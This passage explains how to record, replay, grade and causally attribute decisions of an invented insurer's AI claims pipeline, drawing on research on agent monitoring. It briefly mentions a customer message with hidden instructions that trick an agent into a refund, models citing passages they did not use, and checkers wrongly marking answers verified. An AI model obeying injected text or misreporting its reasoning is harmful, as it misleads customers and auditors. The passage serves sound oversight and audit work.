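The claims pipeline fits the schema reasonably well. Its logic is hybrid, since it combines models with a rule, and the insurer could enter a, c and p as inputs that came from other models. But the schema has no field for a threshold's value or a margin. It has only a list of thresholds breached and a hash of the configuration, and someone without the original file can't read the number 0.60 from a hash. The schema allows extra quality indicators, so the insurer should add the threshold's value and the margin there.

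The insurer seals each completed record with a hash. If the customer proves six weeks later that her claim was genuine, the insurer leaves that record unchanged and adds a new one that refers to it.

The schema has three levels of capture. A lightweight record contains the ten required fields: the schema version, an identifier, the type of decision, the type of logic, the output, whether a person overrode it, the time, a sequence number, the hashes and the capture level. A "sampled" record adds the context and a shortened account of the logic. The system captures this level when a value crosses a limit, such as a high risk or a low confidence score, rather than at random. A full record contains all six groups.

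Solozobov acknowledges that when a machine-learning model makes a decision alone, there is no path of rules to record. The schema can hold the inputs, model version, output and confidence, but not how the model got from the inputs to the output. It also excludes generative systems with open-ended outputs. An LLM judge that answers yes or no seems to fall within its scope, but the record would not show how the judge reached its answer either. Solozobov also expects that, as often happens with documentation, people will keep filling in the fields while their practice moves away from what they write.

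### Replay and re-run

A replay of the refused claim always gives 0.59 and a refusal, because it uses the stored verdicts and calls no model. A re-run calls the components again on the stored inputs, so the judge may return a different verdict.

Chejarla (2026), in *Anchor and Check*, designed a procedure that separates the two. A language model first answers a question at temperature 0, a setting at which it picks the likeliest next token at each step. This answer is the anchor. One or two checks then reach an answer by a different route, either by giving the same model another prompt or by asking a model from a different family. The other prompt might list multiple-choice options in reverse order, for example, or ask for the equations before the solution. A fixed function compares one declared field of the answers, called the decision key, and returns one of five outcomes:

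| Outcome | Condition |
|---|---|
| Agree | All answers are valid and every check matches the anchor |
| Disagree | The anchor is valid, but at least one valid check differs from it |
| Single fallback | The anchor is valid, at least one check is invalid, and no valid check differs |
| Single fallback* | The anchor is invalid, but at least one check is valid |
| Invalid | No answer is valid |

An answer is valid if the program can read it and the decision key has the right type. The system acts without a person only on "agree". It never replaces a valid anchor with a check's answer. A check can lower the recorded confidence but cannot raise it above the anchor's.

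The stored record contains every raw answer with its model, prompt identifier, settings, time and token count. It also contains the values and confidence that the program extracted from each answer, the decision key and its type, the outcome, the final value and confidence, the action taken, and the versions of the record format and of the rule for comparing answers. This is enough for a replay, but a re-run also needs the question and the prompt text, which the insurer would have to keep.

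Chejarla tested the procedure with eight open-weight models on 6,000 questions, for a total of 48,000 evaluations. The questions came from public collections of arithmetic problems, multiple-choice exams and trivia. The anchors were wrong in 23.6% of cases. With both kinds of check, the system acted on 70.1% of the answers, and 5.4% of these were wrong. It sent 84% of all errors to review and acted on the other 16%, roughly 1,800 wrong answers. About a third of the answers it sent to review were correct, so reviewers would spend much of their time confirming correct answers.

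An error goes undetected when the checks repeat it. When the anchor was wrong, a model from another family gave the same wrong answer in 19% to 44% of cases, depending on the task. A second answer from the anchor, sampled at a higher temperature, repeated the error in 41% to 77%. Agreement between different models is therefore better evidence than agreement between two answers from the same model, but it doesn't prove that the answer is correct.

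Other methods caught errors about as well. When Chejarla drew three samples from two models and acted only if all three agreed, the system again automated 70.1% of the answers, with an error rate of 5.6%. These methods could also store their samples for replay. The evidence comes from a single-author preprint that used test questions rather than real decisions, so it supports the design of the record more than any claim about accuracy in an insurance company.

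When Chejarla re-ran the calls for 9,600 of the evaluations, the anchor changed in 7.7% of them, even at temperature 0, and the choice between acting and sending the answer to review changed in 5.2%. The hosted service offered no way to fix the random values. Replaying the stored answers, however, reproduced each original decision exactly. Grynets and colleagues found more variation in an LLM judge of database migrations, which changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items at temperature 0.

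An investigator should therefore use a replay to check whether the rule and thresholds turned the stored verdicts into the right outcome. A re-run, which calls the judge again, shows how stable a verdict is. A yes on the second call does not mean that a stored no was falsified, and a second no may repeat the same mistake.

Replaying a decision under a different rule can change the result. Chejarla's rule for dates matches "2000" with "1 January 2000" because it counts a missing day or month as a match. If a developer later requires complete dates, the same stored answers no longer agree, although the system has already acted on them. Chejarla recommends storing the rule's version and sending such cases to review instead of rewriting the old outcomes.

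### Storage, privacy and retention

Solozobov estimates that a lightweight record takes up 200 to 500 bytes, a sampled one 2 to 5 kilobytes and a full one 5 to 20 kilobytes. He has not measured these sizes in a working system. If they are roughly right, a million full records would need at most 20 gigabytes, excluding the scanned documents, so an insurer has little reason to keep smaller ones. At 100,000 decisions a second, which Solozobov gives as the approximate limit for full capture, full records would take up between 43 and 173 terabytes a day.

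Personal data are a harder problem because a full record may contain medical documents or bank details, and the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires organisations to collect no more than they need and in some cases to erase data on request. Solozobov suggests storing a hash in place of a sensitive input. If someone still has a copy of the document, an auditor can use the hash to confirm that it is the one the system used. If the original is gone, the auditor cannot recover its contents from the hash. The insurer could then still replay the refused claim from a, c and p, but it could not re-run the judge or check its verdict against the documents.

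Alternatively, the insurer could encrypt each customer's data with a separate key and destroy the key when it has to erase the data. Until then, authorised auditors can read the inputs, and afterwards the chain of hashes remains intact. If the insurer keeps records beyond the legal minimum of six months to cover late complaints, it holds personal data for longer. Singh and colleagues point out that provenance data can be sensitive and create new legal duties, so the insurer has to decide who may read them.

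Recording less detail for routine decisions reduces storage and exposure, but makes some errors impossible to trace. A lightweight record of the refused claim would show that the agent refused it on 4 March without human intervention. It would not contain a, c, p or the thresholds, so no later analysis could find the component responsible. If the system keeps more detail only when its confidence is low, it will lack that detail for cases in which a model was confidently wrong.

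Selecting by risk also distorts comparisons. If the insurer wants to know whether the judge has started to answer "no" more often, it needs verdicts from ordinary claims as well as suspicious ones. A random sample would provide them, but would probably not include the claim of the customer who complains. For systems that the EU classes as high-risk, Solozobov recommends at least the middle level for every decision, and full records for those that trigger an alert or a human override. Storage is cheap at an insurer's volumes, so the insurer would do better to keep every verdict, score and threshold for every claim, and to save space and reduce exposure by limiting how long it keeps the documents.

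## How far each entry in the record can be trusted

A complete record can still mislead an investigator, because some entries rest on much better evidence than others. In the record of the refused claim, the insurer's own software logged that the judge answered "Covered: no". Suppose the judge also wrote that it had relied on clause 14 of the policy. The only evidence for that entry is the judge's own statement. In April, an analyst adds her own later conclusion that the judge misread the clause. An evidence grade labels how well an entry is supported, so that later readers do not give all three the same weight.

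### Logged, declared and inferred entries

The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* sorts the connections in a record by origin. Logged entries, which it calls "instrumented", come from the software that runs the agent, and anyone can reproduce them from the log alone. Declared entries are an agent's reports about itself, such as a citation it generated. They are the weakest kind, because a model may cite a passage it did not use or act on stored information it never mentions. Inferred entries come from a person or a model that examines the run afterwards.

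Even a logged entry may establish less than it seems to. The entry c = 0 establishes that the judge answered no, but not that the policy excludes the claim. Similarly, the log can prove that the judge produced its written reasoning, but not that this reasoning describes how it reached its answer, which remains a declaration.

Claims about responsibility are always inferred. Holding the judge responsible for the refusal means claiming that a different answer would have changed the outcome, and no log contains what would have happened. Someone has to work it out, for example by replaying the case or removing a component. These inferences vary greatly in quality. At the invented insurer, anyone can recalculate the total with c = 1, because the combining rule is fixed. If a second language model reads the log and attributes the refusal to the judge, that inference is much weaker. An entry's origin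 is therefore only a starting point for deciding how far to trust it.

Grades also differ from the integrity levels described earlier, since a signature protects an entry from later changes but does not make it true. Text written by outsiders, such as a customer's letter, can falsify provenance. For this reason, *EIO-Agents* (Bousetouane, 2026), a specification for evaluating agents, does not accept user input or retrieved documents as proof of what an agent did.

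### Grading a finding by its weakest support

*ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) presents a program that monitors a software agent. The program collects both what the agent's software reports, such as a call to a tool, and what the operating system shows, such as a program opening a file. It then grades the connections between these events.

| Grade | Support for the connection |
|---|---|
| A | A recorded operating-system call that identifies the program, with a label saying that the connection is causal |
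| B | A snapshot of the running programs, taken at intervals, with the same label |
| C | An event observed during the session without a known program, or a connection labelled as not causal |
| D | An inference, such as a match between a command and a program that started soon after it |
| U | Missing support, or too little information to choose another grade |

A finding that rests on several connections takes the weakest grade among them. Suppose the insurer's investigator suspects that the agent started a program that opened a customer's medical letter and then contacted an outside server. She cites three connections:

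| Connection | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The program opened the letter | Operating-system call | A |
| The program contacted the server | Snapshot | B |
| The agent started the program | Matching command and time | D |

Her finding gets a D. It would get a B if she claimed only that some program had opened the letter and contacted the server, so she can tell that the part blaming the agent needs more evidence. Neither version establishes that the program sent the letter, because, as Wong and Chen point out, opening a file and contacting a server in the same run does not show what data left the machine.

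ExecWeave infers a connection between a command and a program only if exactly one observed program fits. That connection can still be wrong if the right program was not observed. When Wong and Chen removed the true program in a controlled test and left a similar one, ExecWeave could connect the command to the wrong program. ExecWeave takes periodic snapshots, which can miss short-lived programs. A program that ran for about 16 milliseconds appeared in 18 of 30 trials with a snapshot every 20 milliseconds, and in none of 30 with one every half second.

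The grades also depend on correct labels. ExecWeave does not check whether an event came from the source its label names, so a faulty logger can produce an A grade. Wong and Chen measured computing overhead and gaps in observation, but not whether findings with better grades are more often correct.

### What the weakest-link rule loses

The rule makes sense when a finding fails if any one of its supports fails. It is too harsh when several supports point to the same finding independently. Suppose the investigator has three weak clues that the agent started the program, and each is misleading in 20% of cases. If the clues are independent, all three are misleading in only 0.2³ = 0.8% of cases, but the finding still gets a D, the same grade as with one clue. If she had a connection graded A, adding a weak clue would lower the finding to D, so she could get a better grade by leaving evidence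 out.

The grading is too lenient with long chains. A chain of ten B connections gets the same grade as a single B, but if each connection has an independent 90% chance of being correct, the chance that all ten are correct is only 35%.

The investigator could instead grade each independent line of evidence by its least reliable part and list the lines side by side. She would need to be sure that the lines are independent. Two clues from the same faulty log are not, and neither are two answers from the same model. In Chejarla's experiment, such answers often shared an error.

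*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) limits the rule in another way. It describes a system in which several language models check an agent's work, such as a program it has written. They break the agent's account into statements, and a statement that depends on others takes the weakest status among them. The rule doesn't apply to the final result, which the system checks directly against the task's requirements. One of the models lists these requirements without seeing the agent's account. A faulty step in the account removes a reason to believe the result, but the result may still be right.

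### Limiting what each kind of evidence may settle

Sun and colleagues also rank evidence by strength, which determines the verdicts it may settle. At the insurer, the statement to check might be that the agent pays a claim with a total of 0.80 but not one with 0.79.

| Strength | Evidence | May settle | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive | A procedure that decides the statement exactly as written | True or false | Submit both totals to the live program |
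| Bounded | A sound test of a narrower statement, with a list of the assumptions that close the gap | True only | Submit both totals to a test copy, assuming it has the same settings |
| Analytic | A careful reading of the code, with exact quotations, a worked case and listed assumptions | True only | Quote the line that compares the total with 0.80, assuming no other code changes the value |

If the test copy pays at 0.79, it may have old settings, so the failure does not refute the statement about the live program. A successful test is also weaker evidence, because the copy may differ from the live program. The system therefore reports a final result that rests on bounded or analytic evidence as "supported" rather than "verified", and lists the assumptions a sceptic would have to accept. It may use weaker evidence only after recording why stronger evidence is unavailable, and another model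 has to approve the substitution.

The system records where evidence comes from separately from how strong it is. Evidence may come from the agent's log or from the delivered result itself, and a final result supported only by the log stays unverified.

Sun and colleagues tested this on 89 command-line tasks, with five recorded attempts at each. The system ranked the attempts, and it succeeded on a task if an attempt that passed the official test was among those ranked at the top. It succeeded on 80 tasks, while a method that used the same model to give the attempts plain scores succeeded on 74. The ranking could affect the result on only 36 tasks, where some attempts had passed and others had failed. Of those, the system succeeded on 30 and the plain-score method on 24.

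Some of the remaining errors involve circular evidence. One task was to find the document that ranked fifth in similarity to a query. In one attempt, the agent computed the ranking wrongly, and the checking model compared the agent's answer with that same recorded ranking. The two agreed, so the system marked a wrong answer as verified. A stronger model did not make this mistake, but it accepted circular evidence in another task. A strength label can therefore be trusted only as far as the judgment that the chosen procedure tests the statement.

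### Keeping a rating apart from its evidence

*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) rates released versions of agents on up to 40 capabilities, such as whether a run must stop at some limit, from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong). A separate evidence level records what each rating is based on. E1 is documentation and E2 is code, followed by runs by the developer, tests that anyone can repeat, and finally independent testing at E5b. If the documentation describes a strong safeguard but there is no other evidence of it, the rating is 3 and the evidence level is E1.

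Both scales also distinguish an absent safeguard from one that nobody could assess. The latter gets the level E0 and no rating. This distinction mattered when Naik and colleagues applied the model to 30 public agents using only their code and documentation. They could not determine the overall level of 12 agents because the language models serving as judges had not seen the necessary files.

The choice of files affected the results more than the choice of judges. When a new panel of three judges rated the same material, 27 of the 30 agents got the same overall level. In another comparison, the panel changed and so did the files for most agents, and only 11 of 22 levels stayed the same. All the judges came from one family of models, so their agreement may partly reflect shared mistakes.

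An insurer's record would store "covered: no" in one field and the grade of the evidence for that verdict in another. A single "confidence" field would not show whether the judge had a clear answer with poor evidence or an unclear answer with good evidence.

AgentStripes keeps the scales only partly separate, because its overall score combines them. It turns each evidence level into a credit, 0.50 for documentation and 0.70 for most code, and multiplies the credit by the rating divided by 3. A strong safeguard, rated 3, that exists only in the documentation scores 3/3 × 0.50 = 0.50, while an adequate one, rated 2, in the code scores 2/3 × 0.70 ≈ 0.47. Lowering the credit for documentation to 0.45 would reverse the order of the two safeguards, even though code would still rank above documentation. Naik and colleagues describe the credits as uncalibrated conventions that express only an order.

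Averaging letter grades has the same problem. With A = 4, B = 3, C = 2 and D = 1, a finding with supports graded A and D averages 2.5, the same as one with supports graded B and C. Changing A to 10 raises the first average to 5.5 and leaves the second at 2.5. Both sets of numbers preserve the order of the grades, so the grades give no reason to prefer either set.

In AgentStripes, fixed minimum requirements limit how much the scoring settings can affect an agent's final level. For instance, an agent cannot rise above the second of seven stripes until actual runs demonstrate its main safety behaviours. When Naik and colleagues varied the scoring settings, the level earned by score alone changed for a median of 9 of the 30 agents, but the final level changed for at most one, because the minimum requirements held it in place. A minimum such as "at least E3" uses only the order of the levels,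 so nobody has to invent distances between them.

A grade is also not a probability. Someone would have to check many findings graded B and count the correct ones before saying that such findings are correct nine times out of ten. ExecWeave attaches a number between 0.80 and 0.95 to the connections it infers, but Wong and Chen state that this number is not a probability.

### Severe, well supported and probable

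A finding is severe if, were it true, it would do or reveal great harm. It is well supported if the record contains strong evidence for it, and probable if it is likely to be true. The suspicion about the medical letter is severe, but its grade is D. A finding that every time in a log is off by an hour might be harmless and have a grade of A.

A conclusion can have strong support and still be improbable when what it describes is rare. Suppose 100 of the insurer's 10,000 claims contain a forged receipt. The document model flags 90 of these and 495 (5%) of the 9,900 genuine claims. A forged claim is 18 times as likely to be flagged as a genuine one, so a flag is strong evidence of forgery. But only 90 of the 585 flagged claims, or about 15%, are forged. Conversely, a claim that nobody has examined is 99% likely to be genuine, even though its record contains no evidence that it is.

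Confusing how serious a finding is with how well supported it is can lead to bad decisions. If investigators looked only at well-supported findings, they would ignore the medical letter, which deserves a closer look. If they acted on severity alone, they might punish someone for something that never happened. Bousetouane, who works for ProofAgent.ai, separates the two when deciding whether an agent may be released. He treats a failure that only language models have identified as unproven, however many of them agree. Such a failure can be grounds for sending the agent to a human reviewer, but not for blocking its release automatically. He also records whether a failure happened separately from how often it recurs in new runs, because a breach that happened once is still a breach even if nobody can reproduce it.

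### The same verdict from different evidence

A verdict can stay the same while the evidence behind it changes. Yi, Zhang and colleagues studied this in *From Tool State to Scientific Action* (2026), using agents that check biomedical statements against research abstracts. An agent runs a search, reads up to six documents, and answers that the literature supports the statement, refutes it or does not contain enough information. It also cites the sentences it relied on.

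Yi and colleagues had faulty graphics processors that sometimes produced wrong search scores without any error message. They saved both the wrong scores and the correct ones, then gave each set to the same agent on sound hardware. For the main comparison, they chose 27 combinations of a statement and a set of faulty scores where the errors had changed the top ten search results. They planned eight comparisons for each combination, or 216 per model.

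| Model | Completed comparisons | Different documents read | Different sentences cited | Different verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 208 | 1 | 25 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 152 | 32 | 35 | 0 |

None of these things changed when the agent received the correct scores a second time, so ordinary variation between runs is unlikely to explain the changes seen with the faulty scores. In one case, Gemma judged a statement about a protein's role in nerve cell death. It cited a sentence about how cells break down their own parts when given the correct scores, and a sentence about sensing the size of microbes when given the faulty ones. Neither sentence supported the statement, but the verdict was correct both times.

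The numbers do not measure how often this happens in practice. The changes that recurred in all eight comparisons involved only two statements. When Yi and colleagues ran a further test without selecting cases in which the search results had changed, citations differed in 5 of 382 comparisons between faulty and correct scores, and in 8 of 382 between two runs with correct scores. How stable the verdicts were also depended on the prompt. With an earlier prompt without examples, faulty scores changed the verdict in nine comparisons, eight times from wrong to right.

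An insurer that compares only the judge's verdicts before and after a software update could therefore miss a change in the clauses behind them. To detect such a change, the insurer also has to store and compare what the judge read and cited.

### Records that exist but do not apply

Programs can easily check that a cited clause exists, but checking that it applies to the case is harder. Salas (2026), in *Correct Is Not Governed*, tested this difference with MATRIX, a system that records which company policies a language model relied on. The test used 13 records, including drafts and expired exemptions, and five invented cases. Three cases had one applicable policy each, and two had none. Salas ran each case three times under each arrangement.

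The model chose the expected action in all 15 runs when it simply searched the records and cited what it used. But it cited records that did not apply in six of those runs, which were all the runs of the two cases without an applicable policy. For example, it cited a standard for the company's public brand when deciding on a harmless change to the look of an internal tool.

MATRIX adds a separate step in which the model first selects the records that apply. When every case went through this step, all 15 actions were again as expected, and inapplicable citations fell to two runs. When only the cases the model had flagged went through it, there were no inapplicable citations, but the model never flagged the harmless change, so no search took place for it. MATRIX checks that the selected records came from the logged search, but not that they apply, so if the model picks the wrong policy, MATRIX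 stores the mistake unchanged. Naik and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in AgentStripes, where a program confirms that a line quoted by a judge is in the file, but not that it supports the rating.

Replacing the model's judgment with a fixed rule did not solve the problem. Salas wrote rules that stop a decision if a required kind of policy is missing from the file. On 12 complete files from his own test set, they raised no false alarms in 120 runs. On 30 new files that other agents had prepared without seeing the rules, they stopped all 23 incomplete files, but also all seven complete ones. The study is small, has a single author and uses invented cases, and repeated runs of the same five cases are not 15 independent tests. But the difference between checking that a policy is present and checking that it is relevant does not depend on the sample. The insurer should make a logged entry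 that clause 14 was in the policy text the judge received, and a separate inferred entry that the clause applies to this claim, naming the person or model that decided so.

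## Finding the verdict that caused a wrong decision

Once an investigator has a complete record of a wrong decision and knows how far she can trust each entry, she can look for the verdict that caused it. She replaces a stored verdict with another value, applies the combining rule again and checks whether the outcome changes.

The invented insurer should have paid all three of the following claims. Its agent refused Claim A on 4 March, after the judge misread the policy.

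| Claim | a | c | p | s | Tier | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.59 | Refused | c should be 1 |
| B | 0.80 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.79 | Review | None |
| C | 0.40 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.36 | Refused | a should be 0.90, c should be 1 |

A score counts as correct here if a careful expert would give it on the same evidence. Claim B is for an unusually large amount, so 0.45 is a fair plausibility score even though the claim is genuine.

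### But-for causes

A but-for cause is a component whose output, if changed alone, would have changed the outcome. Lawyers use the same test to decide whether an act caused damage. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern (2015) formally defines X = x as a but-for cause of an event if both actually happened and there is some other value x′ such that the event would not have happened if X had been x′.

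In claim A, correcting c from 0 to 1 raises the total to 0.45 + 0.30 + 0.14 = 0.89, and the agent pays. The judge's verdict is therefore a but-for cause of the refusal.

Lowering the review threshold from 0.60 to 0.59 would also have prevented the refusal. But the claim would only have gone to review, where a claims handler might have paid it without noticing what went wrong. The judge would have kept misreading the policy, and other claims with totals between 0.59 and 0.60 would also have gone to review. A change that prevents a bad outcome may therefore hide the error instead of correcting it.

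### The event and the replacement value

The result of the but-for test depends on which event the investigator wants to explain. "Refused" and "not paid" are different events, since a claim that goes to review is also not paid, at least for the moment. Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, discuss a similar choice of event. Heavy rain in April keeps a forest too wet to burn in May, and it burns in June instead. By their definition, the rain caused the June fire but did not cause the forest to burn, because the forest would have burned in May without the rain.

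The result also depends on the value that replaces the suspect verdict. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey of research on LLM agents, describes methods that delete, replace or neutralize a step and then rerun the rest.

The choice matters in claim A. If we replace the judge's answer with the correct one, the total is 0.89 and the agent pays, so the verdict is a but-for cause of both "refused" and "not paid".

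Chaughule and colleagues, who audited the Bitcoin pipeline, use a neutral value instead. For each component, they fix in advance the output that the rest of the pipeline would receive if that component were switched off. For an LLM judge, that output is an abstention. If the insurer counts an abstention as c = 0.5, the total in claim A is 0.74 and the claim goes to review. The verdict is then a but-for cause of "refused" but not of "not paid". Substituting a neutral value shows the effect of having a judge at all. To isolate the effect of the judge's mistake, an auditor would substitute the correct value.

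To find errors, the investigator should replace verdicts only with their correct values. If she allowed any value, she would find too many causes. For example, raising p in claim A from 0.70 to 1 gives a total of 0.65, and raising a from 0.90 to 1 gives 0.64. Either change prevents the refusal, although both scores were correct.

*CausalFlow* (2026), a method for repairing failed runs of LLM agents, has a language model propose several small corrections to each step. A step counts as responsible if at least one correction makes the failed run succeed, so trying more corrections can add steps to the list of responsible ones but never remove any.

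### A wrong outcome without a wrong verdict

Claim B went to review with a total of 0.79, which is 0.01 below the payment threshold. All three verdicts were correct, so replacing them with their correct values would not change the decision. The fault must lie in the combining rule or the threshold, and repairing those is a separate problem. An investigator who assumed that some component was wrong would probably pick the amount model, because it gave the lowest score. Adjusting that model to give higher scores would be the wrong repair, because its score was reasonable for an unusually large amount.

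### Two wrong verdicts in one claim

In claim C, both the document model and the judge were wrong. The investigator can replay the claim with every combination of recorded and correct verdicts:

| Errors left in place | s | Tier | Refused? | Not paid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | Paid | No | No |
| a only | 0.66 | Review | No | Yes |
| c only | 0.61 | Review | No | Yes |
| a and c | 0.36 | Refused | Yes | Yes |

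Correcting either verdict prevents the refusal, but the claim then goes to review instead of being paid. Each verdict is therefore a but-for cause of "refused" but not of "not paid". An investigator who stopped there would have found two wrong verdicts but no cause for the non-payment.

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, offer a measure for such cases. The degree of responsibility of a cause is

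1 / (1 + k)

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause. Something that is not a cause has a responsibility of 0. Their main example is an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six supporters could have reversed the result alone, so k = 0 and each has a responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people must change their votes before any one vote matters, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6.

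For the refusal of claim C, k = 0 and each verdict has a responsibility of 1. For non-payment, the investigator has to correct one verdict before the outcome depends on the other, so k = 1 and each verdict has a responsibility of 1/2.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a gain among players who earned it together. Here it divides an outcome among verdicts. Let v(S) be 1 if the event occurs when the verdicts in the set S keep their recorded values and all others are correct, and 0 if it does not. With n verdicts, the share of verdict i is

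φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every set S of the other verdicts and |S| is the number of verdicts in S. One can picture the errors entering a correct case one at a time, in random order. A verdict's share is the average change in v at the moment its error enters.

The two errors can enter in two orders. The refusal occurs only when the second error enters, so each verdict causes the change in one of the two orders and gets a share of 1/2. Non-payment occurs as soon as the first error enters, so each verdict also gets 1/2 for that. The amount model made no error and gets 0. The shares of a and c are equal because v depends only on the tier, even though the judge's error took 0.30 off the total and the document model's took 0.25.

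| Measure for claim C | "Refused" | "Not paid" |
|---|---|---|
| But-for cause | Both a and c | Neither |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 each | 1/2 each |
| Shapley value | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |

The Shapley shares add up to the whole change in v, which makes them suitable for dividing a cost. Degrees of responsibility can add up to more than 1. In the 6–5 election they total 6, while the Shapley value gives each of the six supporters 1/6. In the 11–0 election, each voter has a responsibility of 1/6 and a Shapley value of 1/11. But in claim C, one correction prevents the refusal while payment requires two. The insurer could learn this from the degrees of responsibility but not from the Shapley values, which are the same for both events.

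### Overdetermination and preemption

An event is overdetermined if it has several causes and each would have been enough by itself. Halpern and Pearl use the example of two arsonists who drop lit matches in a dry forest. In one version, either match is enough to burn the forest down, and in the other, both are needed. Claim C corresponds to both versions, since either error is enough to prevent payment but only the two together lead to refusal.

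To handle overdetermination, Halpern and Pearl define an actual cause by three conditions:

- The suspected cause and the event both happened.
- There is a contingency, meaning a set of changes to other variables, under which changing the suspected cause would prevent the event. If the suspected cause stays as it was, the event must still occur under this contingency. It must also still occur if one makes only some of the changes, or returns variables on the path from cause to event to their actual values.
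- The cause contains nothing superfluous. Lighting a match may be a cause of the fire, but lighting a match and sneezing is not.

If the contingency in claim C is that the judge answers correctly, correcting the document model's score leads to payment, and leaving it at 0.40 leads to review. The score is therefore an actual cause of non-payment, and by the same reasoning so is the judge's verdict.

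Halpern's 2015 definition is stricter because it lets an investigator hold other variables at their actual values but not change them. The two verdicts in claim C are then a cause of non-payment together, but neither is by itself. Halpern proves that every but-for cause is also a cause under the original 2001 definition, the 2005 revision and his own, so the choice of definition matters only in harder cases. He also admits that he knows no convincing argument that any one definition is right.

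In preemption, unlike overdetermination, one cause acts before the other can. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Suzy's throw caused the break but fails the but-for test, because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later.

The same thing could happen at the insurer if it replaced the weighted total with two checks in sequence. Suppose the program refuses a claim if a is below 0.50. Otherwise it calls the judge and refuses the claim if the judge answers no. A genuine claim wrongly gets a = 0.40, and the program refuses it. A later test shows that the judge would also have wrongly answered no. If only the score had been correct, the program would have called the judge and still refused the claim. Correcting only the judge would have changed nothing, because the program never called it, so neither error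 counts as a cause under the but-for test.

By Halpern and Pearl's definition, the score is the cause, because the refusal depends on the score if the judge would have answered yes. The judge fails the definition's second condition. If the score had been correct, the refusal would depend on the judge, but only because the judge would have refused the claim, which did not actually happen. When the investigator returns "refused by the judge" to its actual value of "no", the claim is no longer refused.

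This reasoning works only if the record shows which check refused the claim. Halpern and Pearl compare such information to the evidence in a shooting, where the side the bullet entered may show who fired it. If the record has no field for the check that refused the claim, the two errors look interchangeable.

Even with that field, the Shapley value treats the two errors as interchangeable. It gives each 1/2, because the judge's error would have been enough in a case where the score was correct. Chaughule and colleagues found a similar disagreement in a variant of their pipeline and argue that both measures are right about different things. Actual causation concerns what a component did in one run, and the Shapley value concerns what it contributes across possible configurations. An investigator who has to explain a single refusal to a customer needs actual causation.

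### Searching for causes that act together

*CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) tested how well different methods find causes known in advance. Sharma used a simulation in which software agents resolve payment problems while messages between financial systems arrive late, twice or not at all. He inserted faults into cases that an agent had solved correctly and confirmed that these faults caused a loss. He also added harmless faults so that a method could not succeed just by naming the only fault.

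| Method | One fault causes the loss (169 cases) | Two faults needed (126) | Either of two faults enough (70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair one message at a time | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Find the smallest set of repairs that removes the loss | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Shapley values | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When either fault alone was enough to cause the wrong decision, repairing one message at a time could not correct it, just as no single correction gets claim C paid. Searching for the smallest set of repairs solves this by trying single repairs first, then pairs, then groups of three. The search needed an average of 2.3 replays per case, compared with 280.1 for the Shapley values. An insurer can therefore use the search to find what to fix, and calculate Shapley values if it has to divide a cost.

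Among cases without planted causes where messages had caused a loss, Sharma found that repairing messages one at a time failed to account for the full loss in 27.8%. In 5.6%, no single repair made any difference. These rates depend on how he built the simulation and do not measure how often real systems fail this way. The study is a single-author preprint, and its agents followed fixed programs with no language model, so every replay was exact. Exact replay is more like applying a combining rule to stored verdicts than calling a judge again.

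Sharma also tried a method that could change only the agent's actions. It attributed every loss caused by faulty messages to the agent. In one case, a customer had paid for a $24.99 order, but the message confirming the payment never reached the agent. The agent escalated the case, and the merchant lost $28. Under this method, the agent's error was failing to ship the goods at the start, even though it had no evidence of payment at that point.

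Sharma points out that this result was inevitable because the method had no variable for messages. If the insurer analysed only verdicts, it would make the same mistake and attribute an error caused by a missing page to whichever component read the document. Halpern and Pearl accept that every causal claim depends on the chosen model. They see this as an advantage because people can then argue about which model describes the situation better.

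### When components depend on each other

Replacing a stored verdict is enough only if no other component used it. In the record of claim A, the judge's input included the claim form and the policy text but not the authenticity score. Suppose that in claim C the input had also included the score of 0.40, and that this had influenced the judge's verdict. Correcting the score to 0.90 would then require calling the judge again with the new score. If it now answered yes, the total would be 0.91 and the agent would pay, so the document model's error would be a but-for cause of non-payment after all.

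One new call is not enough, because a judge may answer differently each time. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reruns an agent many times from a chosen step and measures how often the bad outcome recurs. In the paper's example, a customer's message contains hidden instructions to issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The call that issues the refund only carries out the decision made one step earlier.

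Rerunning from an early step also repeats every later one, so even an irrelevant step can seem to matter. Shah therefore selects the latest step at which a new attempt still changes the outcome by more than chance would explain, after which the result is settled.

The preprint tests the method on small artificial pipelines whose causes were known. In one, the outcome was bad only if two steps both went wrong. Rerunning both steps would still fail 9% of the time, which left a total effect of 0.91 to divide among the steps. The estimated Shapley values were 0.44 and 0.45 for these two steps and almost zero for a third, irrelevant one. Measuring one step at a time counted the failure twice, because each step looked fully responsible while the other stayed wrong. The preprint has a single author and uses simulated tools, so it supports the method's logic more than its performance on real agents.

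### When nobody knows the correct verdict

All these calculations require knowing what each component should have answered. Experts often disagree even about where a failure began. For the benchmark *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three people experienced in debugging groups of LLM agents examined failed runs. Before they discussed the cases, their agreement was 0.72 on which agent was responsible and 0.64 on which step, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They then worked towards a consensus.

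*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports even less agreement. Of the steps that at least one of three annotators marked as causing a failure, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by only one. An expert at the insurer has a narrower question to answer, whether the policy covers a claim, but policies can be ambiguous too.

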